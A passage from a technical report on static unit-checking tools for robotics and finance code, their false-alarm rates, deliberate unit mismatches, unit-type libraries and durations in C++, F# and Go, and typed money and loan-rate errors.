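*Phys* (Kate, Ore and colleagues, 2018) labels more variables by also using their names. It gives each clue a probability. For example, a variable called `vel` has a 0.7 probability of being a speed in metres per second, and if the program copies it into another variable, the two have a 0.95 probability of sharing a unit. Phys combines the clues and picks the most likely unit. Of the 246 reports it made on 90 files, 210 (85%) were right.

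On the same files, Phriky-units made 121 reports, of which 118 were right. Phys, which guesses more, found 92 more inconsistencies but also raised 33 more false alarms. The comparison somewhat favours Phys, because the researchers picked 60 of the files from those in which Phys had reported something.

Neither tool distinguishes centimetres from metres, but SA4U, which checks drone flight software, does. In *SA4U*, Taylor, Wang and colleagues (2022) describe how ArduPilot, a widely used open-source autopilot, subtracted a distance in metres from one in centimetres. Suppose a drone is descending at 5 metres per second towards an obstacle 10 metres below it. After two seconds the gap is zero, but the program calculates 1,000 − 10 = 990 centimetres, or 9.9 metres.

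SA4U takes some units from the files that define the drone's messages. To infer others, it runs the autopilot in a simulator and compares each variable with physical quantities whose units are known. If the aircraft always ends up at the height stored in a variable, that variable probably has the same unit as the height. Lowering the confidence threshold for this comparison from 97.5% to 95% would have raised the number of unit labels from 8,613 to 19,841.

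The researchers found 14 new bugs with SA4U in ArduPilot and PX4, another autopilot, and Phys found none of them. PX4's developers accepted a patch for one. ArduPilot's developers confirmed another but hadn't agreed on how to fix it. To measure false alarms, Taylor and colleagues checked the reports on five random files and found that 20 of 32 (62.5%) were right. The 32 include duplicates, so this rate is the least certain of the four.

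PhysFrame checks frames of reference, meaning the origin and axes from which a program measures a position. If a camera sits 0.3 metres in front of a robot's centre and detects an obstacle 2 metres ahead, the obstacle is 2.3 metres from the centre. Both distances to the obstacle are in metres, so confusing them is a kind error. In *PhysFrame* (2021), Kate, Chinn and colleagues report that the tool flagged 190 inconsistencies in 180 ROS projects. Of these reports, 154 (81%) were correct and 36 were false alarms.

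The PhysFrame paper classes 162 of the tool's 190 reports as "technical debt", such as a missing frame name or a name with its two halves reversed, and 138 of those were right (85%). Of the other 28, which concerned correctness, only 16 were right (57%). Eight of the 17 reports of wrong conversions between frames, the category closest to a wrong value, were right.

| Tool | Where it gets its labels | Code tested | Right reports | False alarms |
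|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phriky-units, high confidence | Shared ROS libraries | 213 robotics systems | 40 of 46 | 13% |
| Phriky-units, low confidence | The same | The same | 64 of 171 | 63% |
| Phys | Libraries, names, data flow | 90 ROS files | 210 of 246 | 15% |
| SA4U | Message definitions, simulated flights | Five drone files | 20 of 32 | 38% |
| PhysFrame | ROS conventions and frame names | 180 ROS projects | 154 of 190 | 19% |

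In each case the tool's own developers decided which reports were right. ScType and ABAuditor, which check for accounting bugs, fall in the same range, with about a quarter to a third of their reports wrong.

### Mismatches that programmers write on purpose

In these rates, a report counts as correct if the units don't match, even if the programmer knew about the mismatch and the program works. In *Is it a Bug?* (2024), Canelas, Tabor and colleagues studied how often that happens. They ran Phys on 970 C++ files from its own collection and got 180 reports in 115 files. Two of the researchers split 108 files between them, read the code around each report and checked each other's decisions.

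The researchers sorted the genuine mismatches into three types. An *unintentional* mismatch is a bug or a misunderstanding. An *unforced* mismatch is deliberate but avoidable, usually a shortcut that saves a variable or a message. A *paradigmatic* mismatch is part of a standard robotics technique, and they consider it correct.

| Type | Category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unintentional | General programming mistake | A change of angle goes into a field for the rate of turn |
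| Unintentional | Message misuse | A message for velocities carries the difference between two positions |
| Unforced | Constant reuse | One limit of 0.1 applies to both forward speed and rate of turn |
| Unforced | Message abuse | An angle travels in the unused height field of a robot that stays on the floor |
| Paradigmatic | Differential drive | The program adds a forward speed to a rate of turn |
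| Paradigmatic | Control | An error in an angle sets a rate of turn |
| Paradigmatic | Geometry by hand | The program adds the sine of an angle to a position |
| Paradigmatic | Small-angle approximation | An angle serves as a ratio, because sin θ is close to θ |

Only a minority were general programming mistakes, and the small-angle approximation occurred once. The first row comes from a typo, `dth` instead of `vth`. A robot that turns 0.01 radians in 0.02 seconds is turning at 0.5 radians per second, but the program reports 0.01. A controller that receives such a low figure may steer much too hard, which is dangerous in a heavy robot.

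Combining this study with the Phys test gives a rough upper limit on the share of reports that point to an ordinary mistake. If 85% of reports are genuine mismatches and fewer than half of those are ordinary mistakes, the share is below 43%. The limit is rough because the two samples differ, as Canelas and colleagues also collected low-confidence reports. It also does not count message misuse, which can cause trouble when another team reuses the code.

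It isn't always clear whether a report is wrong or has found a deliberate mismatch. Kate and colleagues counted two reports as false alarms because a variable called `max_velocity` limited both forward speed and rate of turn. Canelas and colleagues, apparently looking at the same file, classed this as a genuine mismatch, which they called "constant reuse". They have a good argument, since raising the limit on forward speed would also let the robot turn faster.

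### Wheel speeds with their units written out

A differential-drive robot has one powered wheel on each side and steers by running them at different speeds. Canelas and colleagues show code that calculates the two speeds from a forward speed and a rate of turn. Leaving aside the signs, which depend on which way each motor faces, it amounts to this:

```
left  = forward - turn
right = forward + turn
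```

The forward speed is in metres per second and the rate of turn is in radians per second, so a unit checker flags both lines. The full formula doesn't contain this mismatch, although the researchers call it inevitable. *Simulation of robot swarms for learning communication-aware coordination* (2023) calculates the wheel speeds from the rate of turn, the distance between the wheels and the distance to the point the robot is circling.

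Call the rate of turn ω, the distance between the wheels b, and the distance from the circled point to the robot's centre R. In a left turn, the left wheel follows a circle of radius R − b/2 and the right wheel one of radius R + b/2. A wheel's speed is the radius of its circle times ω, and the robot's forward speed v is ωR, so:

```
left  = ω · (R - b/2) = v - ω · b/2
right = ω · (R + b/2) = v + ω · b/2
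```

A radian is an arc length divided by a radius, so every term is now in metres per second. The short version omits b/2, so it gives the right speed only if the wheels are exactly 2 metres apart.

If a robot with wheels 0.5 metres apart should move at 1 metre per second while turning at 0.4 radians per second, the correct wheel speeds are 0.9 and 1.1 metres per second. The short version gives 0.6 and 1.4, so the robot turns at (1.4 − 0.6) / 0.5 = 1.6 radians per second, four times the intended rate. Someone steering with a joystick may learn to compensate by pushing it less.

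F# accepts the full formula:

```
let forward = 1.0<m/s>
let turn    = 0.4<rad/s>
let reach   = 0.25<m/rad>             // half the wheel distance

let left  = forward - turn * reach    // 0.9 m/s
let right = forward + turn * reach    // 1.1 m/s
let wrong = forward - turn            // compiler error
```

The unit of `reach` looks odd because `reach` is the distance a wheel travels for each radian the robot turns. The programmer has to measure the wheels, name the constant and pass it to every function that needs it, but can then adapt the program to a robot of a different width with one change.

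An easier way to clear the error is to write `turn * 1.0<m/rad>`, but this leaves the robot turning four times too fast. It does make the assumption visible in the code, so a reviewer can ask why a small robot has wheels 2 metres apart.

Canelas and colleagues suggest that a checker should recognize differential drives and ignore them. It could look for two consecutive operations on metres per second and radians per second, with one sign reversed. This would remove many unwanted reports, but it would also hide errors where somebody forgot the wheel distance.

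Kate and colleagues used Phys to find a real bug with nearly the same mixture of units. A program for the Summit XL robot subtracted a wheel's rotation rate from a target speed in metres per second, without first dividing the target by the wheel's radius. With a radius of 0.1 metres, a robot that should travel at 1 metre per second needs its wheels to turn at 10 radians per second, but the program would set a target of only 1. The researchers say engineers often respond to a sluggish robot by making its motors more sensitive, which can make it unstable. The suggested rule might not match this line, but a broader rule that ignored every clash between metres per second and radians per second would hide the bug.

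### A controller's gain

The proportional (P) controller is another frequent source of deliberate mismatches. It applies a correction proportional to how far the robot is from where it should be. In the example from Canelas and colleagues, the program multiplies an angle error by a constant gain, `angle_Kp`, and uses the result as a rate of turn. If the gain is a pure number, the program is using an angle as a rate.

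A gain of "per second" makes the units consistent:

```
let gain  = 0.5<s^-1>
let error = 0.1<rad>
let turn  = error * gain              // 0.05 rad/s
```

The label also has a practical meaning. At a gain of 0.5 per second, the robot starts turning at a rate that would remove the error in two seconds if sustained. Labeling takes little work here, because the programmer labels only one constant and the limits on the result.

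Units take more thought in more elaborate controllers. Many add a second term for the error's running total and a third for its rate of change. If the error is an angle and the output a rate of turn, the second gain is in "per second squared" and the third is a pure number. Engineers usually find all three gains by trial, so they may never have worked out the units. A reusable controller also has to accept errors in metres or degrees Celsius, which requires the unit variables that F# provides.

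Hand-written geometry code follows the same pattern. One program in the study adds the sine of the robot's heading to its position in metres. The program is probably calculating a point 1 metre ahead, and multiplying the sine by `1.0<m>` would make that distance explicit.

All three techniques leave out a constant that happens to equal 1 in the chosen units, so they fail Kennedy's test that a program should behave the same when the units change. If speeds are in feet per second instead of metres per second, a forward speed of 1 becomes 3.28 while the rate of turn stays at 0.4, and the short wheel formula produces a gentler curve. A strict type system is therefore right to reject these techniques, even where the robot works. Whether fixing them is worth the programmer's time depends on how likely the units or the robot are to change.

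### Adding two currencies on purpose

Financial code has a problem similar to the missing 1. ScType forbids adding amounts of two different tokens, which a crypto exchange normally shouldn't do. But Trail of Bits points out that Curve, a crypto exchange, does this in its "stable pools", which hold tokens designed to keep nearly equal values. For example, a pool with 400 of one dollar-backed token and 600 of another holds about $1,000.

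With unit types, the programmer would multiply each amount by a rate of 1 dollar per token before adding. This requires two constants and a few extra multiplications, which add a small fee each time a contract runs on a blockchain unless the compiler removes them. The constants also show where the formula depends on each token being worth $1. If the second token falls to 90 cents, the pool is worth $940, but a plain sum still gives 1,000.

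A checker that uses only the token names will report every such pool. Exempting all sums of dollar-backed tokens would stop those reports, but the checker would then also miss a lending contract that treats one token as another by mistake.

### Why the tools misjudge correct code

Some false alarms have nothing to do with deliberate mismatches. In one program from the Canelas study, simplified here, a variable has different units on different paths:

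```
if (x_forward) { rotate = y;  forward = x; }
else           { rotate = x;  forward = y; }
```

Here `x` comes from a speed field and `y` from a rate-of-turn field. Only one branch runs at a time, and the units are consistent within each branch. Phys combines the branches, assigns `rotate` two units and reports an error. A tool that followed each path separately would avoid this false alarm but would be slower. In a strict type system, `rotate` can have only one unit, so the programmer would have to convert explicitly in one of the branches.

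Phys also analyzes one file at a time. If a program writes an angle into a message's height field, Phys can't check whether the receiving program, in another file, uses it as an angle or as a height.

Relying on variable names can also cause false alarms. Kate and colleagues list a variable called `width` that held a scaling factor, and one called `run_vel` that held both forward speeds and rates of turn. Variables that held more than one kind of quantity, like `run_vel`, accounted for most of the false alarms in their larger sample. Taylor and colleagues avoided names because a variable called `altitude` in drone code may be in metres or centimetres, but simulation could also lead SA4U to label `emergency_mode_alt` as centimetres when it was in metres. SA4U also failed to recognize some unit-conversion functions that programmers had written, so it reported errors in correctly converted values.

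Declared units remove the guesswork behind these mistakes, so a team that switches from a guessing tool to a strict type system avoids false alarms caused by wrong guesses. It still gets false alarms when code mismatches units deliberately.

### How many false alarms will developers accept?

Canelas and colleagues warn that irrelevant reports make developers distrust a tool. One work they cite, *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018), is by engineers who run such tools across the company. The Google team limits "effective false positives", which are reports that lead to no useful action by the developer, to 10% of warnings in code review. It allows none from checks that stop a program from compiling.

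None of the four tools meets the 10% limit, though Phriky-units comes close with its high-confidence reports. Google's measure is also stricter than the researchers', because a correct report that a developer ignores counts against the tool. The best evidence of how often developers reject correct reports comes from PhysFrame. Kate and colleagues sent developers 52 of its reports, all of which the researchers had already judged correct. Of the 18 that got an answer, developers fixed or acknowledged 15 and declined three, either because nobody maintained the project or because they saw no need to follow the conventions. If developers declined one in six correct reports, about a third of all PhysFrame's reports would be either wrong or declined. The true figure could be higher, since 34 reports got no answer, but volunteers leave messages unanswered for many reasons.

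Ore and colleagues asked ten robotics researchers from six laboratories whether each of eight unit inconsistencies was problematic. Of the 80 answers, 45 were "yes", 27 "maybe" and eight "no". Adding a force to a torque got seven "yes" answers, but storing a value in a field meant for another unit got two. One researcher, who gave half of the "no" answers, said the method would get "hung up in hacks that actually are workable solutions".

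Other reports point to clearly real errors. The *Artifact (software + dataset) for "Phys"* page describes a program that should calculate the distance √(x² + y²) but uses `y + y` instead of `y * y`. For x = 3 and y = 4, it gives about 4.1 instead of 5. A test with y = 2 would miss the error, because 2 + 2 equals 2 × 2. When Ore and colleagues asked about a distance formula that mixed metres with square metres in this way, the developers fixed it immediately.

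The total burden on developers also depends on how often a tool reports an error, which a percentage doesn't show. Phriky-units made its 46 high-confidence reports on 934,124 lines of code, so it raised one false alarm for every 156,000 lines. With low-confidence reports included, it raised one for about every 8,300 lines. At that rate, a developer on a project of 50,000 lines would have to dismiss about six, and most tools let developers mark a report so that it doesn't return. That burden seems reasonable for drone software. Taylor and colleagues cite an earlier study in which unit errors made up more than 10% of bugs in drone software, and over 30% of those errors caused crashes.

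The 10% limit makes more sense for a check that runs on every change, and AI agents can produce many changes. Their code probably contains the usual robotics shortcuts, since they were trained on public code that is full of them. If newer models make fewer real unit errors but keep the shortcuts, precision will fall even though the checker hasn't changed. For example, if 40 of 100 reports are real errors and a newer model halves those errors but still triggers the other 60 reports, precision drops from 40% to 25% (20 of 80).

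Strict unit types, however, may be less of a burden when an AI writes the code. Naming a wheel distance or labelling a gain is tedious for a person but takes an agent seconds. The zero limit for compile errors would then matter less, provided the agent looks up the wheel distance rather than inventing one.

### Can AI sort the reports?

An AI system could read each report before a person does and dismiss the harmless ones. ABAuditor removed more than half of its false alarms by having the model recheck its labels. That is encouraging, but those false alarms came from wrong labels, which a model can often correct by rereading the code. When a mismatch is deliberate, the labels are already correct, and the model would have to work out whether the programmer left out the wheel distance on purpose.

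An AI filter also has to be very accurate to reach Google's limit of 10% false alarms. Suppose a checker makes 246 reports, of which 100 are real errors and 146 are false alarms. If the filter dismisses 80% of the false alarms and mistakenly dismisses 10% of the real errors, 29 false alarms and 90 real errors remain, so about a quarter of the remaining reports are false alarms. To get down to 10%, the filter would have to dismiss 93% of the false alarms without losing any more real errors.

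The ten real errors the filter dismissed would be hard to notice, because nobody reads the reports it removes. Ranking the reports is safer than deleting them. Canelas and colleagues propose a similar ranking without AI, in which unintentional mismatches require an immediate fix, unforced ones produce a warning and paradigmatic ones produce nothing. A low-priority note for paradigmatic mismatches would be better, because the Summit XL bug closely resembles them.

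False alarms can do more harm when a tool repairs errors automatically. *Dimensional Analysis Made Easy* (Taylor, 2024) presents Scalpel, a companion tool that corrects the errors SA4U finds. In one example, a program compares a height difference in centimetres with a limit in metres, and Scalpel multiplies the limit by 100. This fix is correct if the unit labels are right, but if SA4U has mistaken metres for centimetres, as it did with `emergency_mode_alt`, the same repair would make a correct program wrong by a factor of 100. With a false alarm rate near 38%, a person should approve each repair.

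Researchers could measure the risks of filtering and repair by planting unit errors in working code that also contains deliberate mismatches, then counting how many planted errors the AI system dismisses and how many correct lines it changes. As with labels, the model that sorts the reports shouldn't be the one that wrote the code.

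## Why do few programmers use unit types?

Computer scientists proposed unit checking in the 1970s, but many programs still store a speed or a price as a bare number. Pusz and colleagues, who want to add units to standard C++, write that plenty of modern production code uses `double` for physical quantities, just as programmers did in 1998. This is their impression after years of building unit libraries, not a count. Researchers at Uppsala University have asked programmers why they don't use unit types, and AI could remove only some of the reasons they gave.

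### A crowded field

McKeever, Bennich-Björkman and Salah (2021), in *Unit of measurement libraries, their popularity and suitability*, describe a search of seven code-hosting sites for unit libraries, whose roughly 3,700 results the researchers narrowed to the 38 most comprehensive and best developed. *Quantity Checking through Unit of Measurement Libraries, Current Status and Future Directions* (McKeever, Paçaci and Bennich-Björkman, 2019) gives two intermediate counts from the group's work, with close to 300 active libraries for the 20 most popular languages and 82 left after a selection by features, reputation and stage of development.

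The 3,700 is a count of search results, though it sometimes appears as a count of working libraries, including in the group's own survey paper. The figure of 300 better describes how many libraries programmers can choose from, and that is still about 15 per language.

Unit libraries have no common interface, so a length from one can't be passed directly to a function written for another. The same call can also return different things in different libraries. *Let the Compiler Check Your Units* (Wu, 2026) compares two C++ libraries, Au and mp-units. The call `distance.in(m)` returns the bare number 9.8 in Au, but 9.8 metres, with the unit still attached, in mp-units.

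Programmers also risk choosing a library whose development later slows. In 2019 McKeever and colleagues called Boost.Units the de facto standard for C++ and described it as actively developed. Wu leaves it out of his 2026 comparison because it has seen little development since.

A forum thread, *Any testimonials for any C++ units of measure library?*, shows how new libraries keep appearing. A developer on a small team asks for success stories and worries about the time needed to learn a library. Of the two people who reply, one recommends mp-units, having used it in half a dozen small programs but no major project. The other offers a library they have just built, because the one at work needed several lines of code for each new unit.

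### The reasons programmers give

*Lack of Adoption of Units of Measurement Libraries* (Salah and McKeever, 2020) surveyed 91 practitioners from online forums and interviewed three developers and a scientist. The reasons for not using unit libraries included not knowing about them, worries about performance, and development processes that leave units out. The 2021 paper adds that some people found the libraries cumbersome in practice. Because the survey relied on forum volunteers, it can show which reasons exist but not how common each one is among programmers in general. The volunteers had probably also thought about units more than most programmers, so the survey may understate how many don't know about the libraries.

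The worry about performance is justified for libraries that check units while the program runs, such as Pint, but mostly not for those that check them before it runs. Wu shows that multiplying a mass by an acceleration in mp-units compiles to a single machine instruction, the same as for plain numbers. Compiling does take longer, though Wu's example compiles noticeably faster with Au than with mp-units.

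Complaints that unit types are awkward to use are harder to dismiss. According to Wu, Boost.Units was notorious for long, hard-to-read error messages, although newer libraries have improved on this. An error message that takes ten minutes to decipher can be more trouble than the mistake it reports, especially in a short program.

Units can disappear even after someone has recorded them. Engineers often design a system in a modelling language that supports units and then generate code from the model. *From Quantities in Software Models to Implementation* points out that the units may be lost at that step unless someone has set up the process to preserve them. Recorded units can also be inconsistent if nobody checks them. CellML, a language for models of biological systems, has a unit for every variable. McKeever and colleagues report that when a researcher ran a validation tool on CellML's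 public collection of models, 60% of the invalid models had inconsistent units.

They also describe an objection to labelling every value. Research groups have their own conventions, so the units may be obvious within a group. A physicist may state an energy as 2 electronvolts per formula unit where a chemist would write 193 kilojoules per mole, and neither needs a label until they combine their programs. On this view, units belong in the interfaces between components and not in every statement. Labelling only the interfaces would have covered the Mars Climate Orbiter error but not the Uranium Finance one, where both scaling constants were in the same function.

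McKeever and colleagues link the low use of unit types to Mancur Olson's theory of collective action, which concerns burdens and benefits that fall on different people. The theory fits units well because the team that labels its code with units does the work now, while much of the benefit goes to whoever connects another program to that code years later.

Some companies can't use a unit library even if their programmers want one. Makers of cars and medical devices often have to follow safety standards, and many forbid outside software that lacks official certification. Certification requires a specification to check the software against, and open-source libraries often don't have one. According to Pusz and colleagues, such companies then write simple wrappers of their own or go back to `float` and `int`.

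### Waiting for C++29

A unit library in the C++ standard would have a specification and a common interface, and every compiler would eventually include it. The proposal to add one has advanced in 2026. Pusz's *Report from the Croydon 2026 ISO C++ Committee meeting* describes a series of votes in March in which nobody opposed the proposed scope. In the vote on kind errors, the committee's library group agreed by 34 to none, with three neutral, that there is value in separating quantities that share a unit, such as width and height.

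Support was weaker in June, when a smaller group of numerics specialists voted eight to three, with one neutral, to send the proposal on, according to Pusz's *Report from the Brno 2026 ISO C++ Committee meeting*. Another vote that week encouraged work on a third type of quantity, for totals measured from a natural zero, alongside the existing types for differences and points on a scale. One member objected that three sets of rules were too much to learn and doubted that anyone needed them for anything but temperature.

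The library group was due to discuss the design in Brazil in November. Sutter (2026) reports in *C++26 is done (again)!* that attendees spent most of the six-day meeting on objections to a different feature, after the international ballot on C++26 failed, and that fewer subgroups met than usual. He does not include units in his highlights for the next version. The target is still C++29, so most programmers would have to wait until about 2030 even if there are no delays.

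The first release may also lack metres and seconds. *Minimal SI* (Pusz, 2026) lists the definitions that the standard would need for the International System of Units, so the committee can decide how much to include. The committee has reason to go slowly because it can hardly change an interface once programs depend on it. Pusz, who does the work unpaid, has asked companies that use mp-units in production for reports.

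Built-in support alone hasn't made unit types common. F# has had units since 2008, but only teams that choose F# can use them, and few teams choose a language for its units. One developer on CodeProject wrote a separate library because F# discards units before the program runs, and the developer's data files could contain new units. Ada, a language common in aerospace, has had unit packages since the 1980s. In *SI Units poll*, an Ada programmer who published on the subject in 2003 lists three current options and asks whether anyone has used such a method in operational software.

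Download counts and GitHub stars don't reliably show how many people use a unit library. In September 2025, ecosyste.ms' *pypi.org "units-of-measurement" keyword* listed the Python package typedunits with 46,800 downloads in a month but only eight stars (GitHub bookmarks), and quantulum with 119 stars but only 21 downloads. Automatic installations can produce thousands of downloads without anyone choosing the package, and people can star a package without using it. Pusz and colleagues say that their libraries have over 90% of the stars among C++ unit libraries, which shows their lead over other unit libraries but not how many C++ projects use units.

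### Durations, the exception

Programmers who would never install a unit library use typed durations every day. C++ has had them in its standard `chrono` library since 2011, and Go since its first release. Java added a `Duration` type in 2014. In C++, a program that should pause for half a second contains:

```
this_thread::sleep_for(500ms);
```

The suffix is short, and the function rejects a bare 500. The library also separates points in time from durations. Wu explains that subtracting one point from another gives a duration, but adding two points is an error because "3 o'clock plus 4 o'clock" has no meaning. Like mp-units, `chrono` blocks automatic conversions that could lose a fraction, such as from whole milliseconds to whole seconds.

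Three features of duration types probably helped them spread, though this is inferred from their design, not measured. They come with the language, so nobody has to choose or approve a library. They cover one dimension, so nobody has to learn the rules for combining units such as metres and kilograms. Most importantly, common functions require them. To pause a program with `time.Sleep`, for example, a Go programmer has to pass a duration, even if they don't care about units.

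Java shows what happens without that requirement. `Thread.sleep` took only bare numbers until 2022, eight years after `Duration` arrived, and it still accepts them.

| Code | If the programmer passes a bare 30 | Multiplying one duration by another |
|---|---|---|
| C++ `sleep_for` | Compiler error | Compiler error |
| Java `Thread.sleep` | Waits 30 milliseconds | Compiler error |
| Go `time.Sleep` | Waits 30 nanoseconds | Compiles |

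Go stores a duration as a whole number of nanoseconds and lets a number typed directly into the code become a duration without a unit:

```
time.Sleep(30)                  // 30 nanoseconds
time.Sleep(30 * time.Second)    // 30 seconds

n := 30
time.Sleep(n)                   // compiler error
time.Sleep(time.Duration(n))    // 30 nanoseconds
```

The compiler rejects the third call, so it is safe. But the quickest way to clear the error is to write the fourth call, which compiles and is wrong by a factor of a billion if `n` is in seconds. Python's `time.sleep(30)` waits 30 seconds, so a person or an AI system that translates a Python program into Go line by line can easily make this mistake.

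The opposite mistake is to apply the unit twice. If `timeout` is already a duration of 30 seconds, `timeout * time.Second` multiplies 30 billion by 1 billion. The product overflows a 64-bit integer and becomes negative, which makes `time.Sleep` return immediately. A checker that tracks the exponents of units would have rejected the result as seconds squared.

Durations, like other unit types, lose their units when data enters or leaves a program. Go's `encoding/json` package reads `"timeout": 30` into a duration field as 30 nanoseconds, and it rejects the clearer `"30s"` unless the programmer writes extra code.

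### Money and coins

Money libraries usually store an amount with a currency code and compare the codes while the program runs. Joda-Money, a Java library, raises an error if a program adds dollars to euros. A compile-time check would be awkward in most shops and banks, where the same code handles whichever currency the customer has. Exchange rates also change, so Pusz's library treats them as values that the program looks up for a particular time, as he told the C++ committee's education group.

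A good money type also records how many decimal places each currency uses. Many payment systems take amounts as whole numbers of the smallest unit, so 1000 means $10.00 or ¥1,000, because the yen has no smaller coin in use. A program that multiplies every price by 100 before sending it charges customers paying in yen 100 times too much. A money library can prevent this error by doing the conversion itself, unless the programmer takes the bare number out first.

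Move, a language for blockchain programs, checks currencies at compile time. On the Sui blockchain, a coin has the type `Coin<T>`, where `T` is the currency. A function that accepts `Coin<USDC>` rejects `Coin<SUI>`, and a program can merge two coins only if their types match. Programmers get this check by default because Sui's standard library defines coins this way. Aptos, another blockchain that uses Move, also started with typed coins. Its newer asset standard identifies the currency by a stored reference, which is more flexible but delays the check until run time.

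Typed coins protect transfers of money better than they protect arithmetic. To calculate what a deposit is worth, a program reads the coin's value as a `u64`, a plain whole number, and multiplies it by a price, which is usually another plain number. Moonwell's error would have compiled in Move, because the token was right and only its price was in the wrong currency. Preventing that error would take a typed price as well as a typed coin.

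### Does AI remove the cost?

AI systems can write the unit labels, which is the most tedious part of the work. In the labelling experiments, a language model was far faster than programmers, though their tasks differed. Faster labelling may lead more teams to adopt unit types, but that is conjecture, because writing the labels was only one of the obstacles. An AI system can't certify a library, for example, or recover a unit that nobody wrote down.

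The test with chemical reactors showed that models don't necessarily use unit types when they are available, probably because they learn from public code, most of which has no units. Fine-tuning changed this behavior in that test. For a current model, a line in the project's instructions telling it to use unit types may be enough, but the test doesn't show that.

Adding unit types to old code looks like a good job for an agent, provided somebody can verify that the program still does the same thing. This is fairly simple in F# because the compiler discards units, so a tool can strip the new unit annotations and compare the rest with the original line by line. A person should review any remaining difference, since it is either a repair or a new mistake.

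Libraries that convert units can change the arithmetic itself. Suppose an old program adds two masses in grams, 2000 + 500, and an agent rewrites the line with SI, a small C++ library:

```
auto mass = 2_kg + 500_g;      // 2 kg
auto mass = 2.0_kg + 500_g;    // 2.5 kg
```

Both numbers in the first line are whole, so the library gives the answer in whole kilograms and drops the 500 grams, as Wu found. The agent would have introduced a wrong value while adding types meant to prevent wrong values. Au and mp-units return 2,500 grams in both cases.

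Somebody also has to read the result. Here is the declaration of a function in ordinary C++, followed by a version for mp-units:

```
double force(double mass, double accel);

QuantityOf<isq::force> auto force(
    QuantityOf<isq::mass> auto mass,
    QuantityOf<isq::acceleration> auto accel);
```

The second version gives a reviewer more information, but it is more than twice as long and uses terms the reviewer has to learn. This adds to reviewers' workload, which had already grown at the firm that He and colleagues studied. A team could reduce the reading by having people review only the declarations and the points where numbers enter the code, and letting the compiler check the arithmetic in between.

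Programmers may also learn less about units if an agent handles the errors. According to Pusz's Brno report, members of the C++ education group observed that the compiler works as a teacher, because a student with a wrong idea gets an error and comes to ask why. When an agent writes the code, it gets the error and fixes the line, and the programmer may never see it. A programmer who hasn't seen such errors will be less prepared to notice a false unit label later.

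AI agents could also make the crowding worse, because an agent can write a private unit library in minutes, which may seem easier than choosing among 15 existing ones. Pusz and colleagues warn that such libraries have many special cases that most developers discover only in production, and the missing 500 grams suggest they are right. A private library also doesn't help the next team, which will have its own.

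Teams that want unit types now could copy what worked for durations by choosing a maintained library and starting with a few functions that take numbers from outside, such as those that set a price, fee or timeout. These functions would reject numbers without units. In the invented lending service, the function that sets `token_price` would accept only dollars per token. An agent could then gradually convert the code behind it, while every new caller, human or AI, would have to state a unit from the start.

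## Which business meanings escape types, and what other checks catch them?

A function that accepts only dollars still accepts the wrong dollar amount, such as a fee that includes tax when the function needs the fee before tax. A more specific type can catch many errors like this, where the code uses one kind of amount in place of another. It can't show that a price is out of date or that a risk committee chose a different limit, because those facts are outside the program.

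### Different quantities in the same unit

Torque and energy share a unit, because a newton-metre is a joule, so a library that tracks only dimensions will convert one into the other. According to *A Theory of Conversion Relations for Prefixed Units of Measure* (2022), such a library will also convert becquerels, which count radioactive decays per second, into revolutions per minute.

One way to distinguish torque from energy is to count the radian, the unit of angle, as a base unit. Torque is then measured in joules per radian, as *The role of unit systems in expressing and testing the laws* (2019) explains, and multiplying it by the angle turned gives an energy. The C++ library Boost.Units does this, although Boost lists a few other SI units that the library can't tell apart. *Magnitudes Reborn* (2019), however, argues that torque and energy are the same kind of quantity, measured in newton-metres,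 and that torque differs only in having a direction.

Another remedy is to name the quantities. The C++ library mp-units, as described in *Systems of Quantities*, arranges the names in trees. Width and height are both lengths, and radius and diameter are both widths. A function that takes a length therefore accepts a radius, but a function that takes a radius rejects a diameter unless the programmer casts it. Adding a width to a height gives a plain length.

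The tree spares the programmer from writing many rules. The documentation names 13 lengths, and a checker without a tree would need a rule for adding each of their 91 pairs, counting each length paired with itself. With a tree, the programmer declares each quantity once, under its parent, and the library finds the nearest common ancestor of any two. ABAuditor has no such tree and needs 119 rules for a vocabulary that starts with six financial meanings.

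Some quantities shouldn't mix, even when they share a parent quantity. Hydraulic engineers express pressure as the height of a column of liquid, and 2 metres of mercury exert the same pressure as 27.2 metres of water. In mp-units, a programmer can declare the two heights as distinct kinds, so that adding them is an error. Converting a height of mercury to a height of water then requires a function that multiplies by mercury's density relative to water, 13.6.

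Amounts with and without tax need the same treatment. The F# code below puts each in a *wrapper type*, a new type that contains an ordinary number and hides it from ordinary arithmetic. "Net" means before tax and "gross" means with tax:

```
type Net   = Net of float<usd>
type Gross = Gross of float<usd>

let addTax (Net x) = Gross (x * 1.20)

let fee   = addTax (Net 2.50<usd>)    // Gross 3.00
let wrong = addTax fee                // compiler error
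```

A wrapper type catches the invented lending service's mistake of adding tax to a fee that already included it, but it also blocks harmless arithmetic. To add two net fees, the programmer has to write a function that unwraps both, adds them and wraps the result.

A user's balance and the service's reserve may both be in USDC. Giving each its own wrapper type stops a withdrawal function from paying a user out of the reserve. But charging a fee moves money from the balance to the reserve, so some function has to unwrap both, and inside that function the compiler checks only units. A team that uses wrappers should keep such functions few and short, and review them carefully.

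Multiplication is harder to check than addition. In McKeever's system, a number can have a name such as "torque" as well as a unit. Adding torque to work is an error, but multiplying two named numbers gives a result with no name, because the system can't determine what the product means. His example is the energy of a spinning turbine, which is half its moment of inertia times the square of its rotation speed, ½Iω². A programmer who writes ½I/t², where t is how long the motor ran, gets a wrong number with the right unit. McKeever proposes putting every multiplication inside a function with named inputs and a named result, so that passing a time to a function that requires a rotation speed is an error.

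He acknowledges that naming every input is cumbersome and would force programmers to duplicate many functions. The names can also be wrong. In the published example, the code gives the turbine's kinetic energy the name it uses for torque, and the checker accepts it.

### One loan, five wrong payments

Rates cause more trouble than amounts because programs usually store them as pure numbers. Suppose a customer borrows $10,000 for five years at 12% a year, compounded monthly. The monthly rate r is 1%, and the loan has 60 equal payments:

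```
payment = loan * r / (1 - (1 + r)^-60)
        = 10000 * 0.01 / (1 - 1.01^-60)
        = 222.44
```

The contract states a yearly percentage, but the formula needs a monthly fraction. The conversion can go wrong in several ways:

| Mistake | Monthly rate used | Payment | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | $222.44 | |
| Reads 12 as a fraction, not a percentage | 100% | $10,000.00 | A unit for percent |
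| Reads 12 as basis points (hundredths of a percent) | 0.01% | $167.18 | A unit for basis points |
| Uses the yearly rate as a monthly one | 12% | $1,201.34 | The units "per month" and "per year" |
| Divides by 12 twice | 0.083% | $170.94 | The same |
| Treats the nominal rate as an effective one | 0.949% | $219.36 | A wrapper for each sort of rate |

Without interest, the payment would be $166.67, so the basis-point mistake makes the loan almost free.

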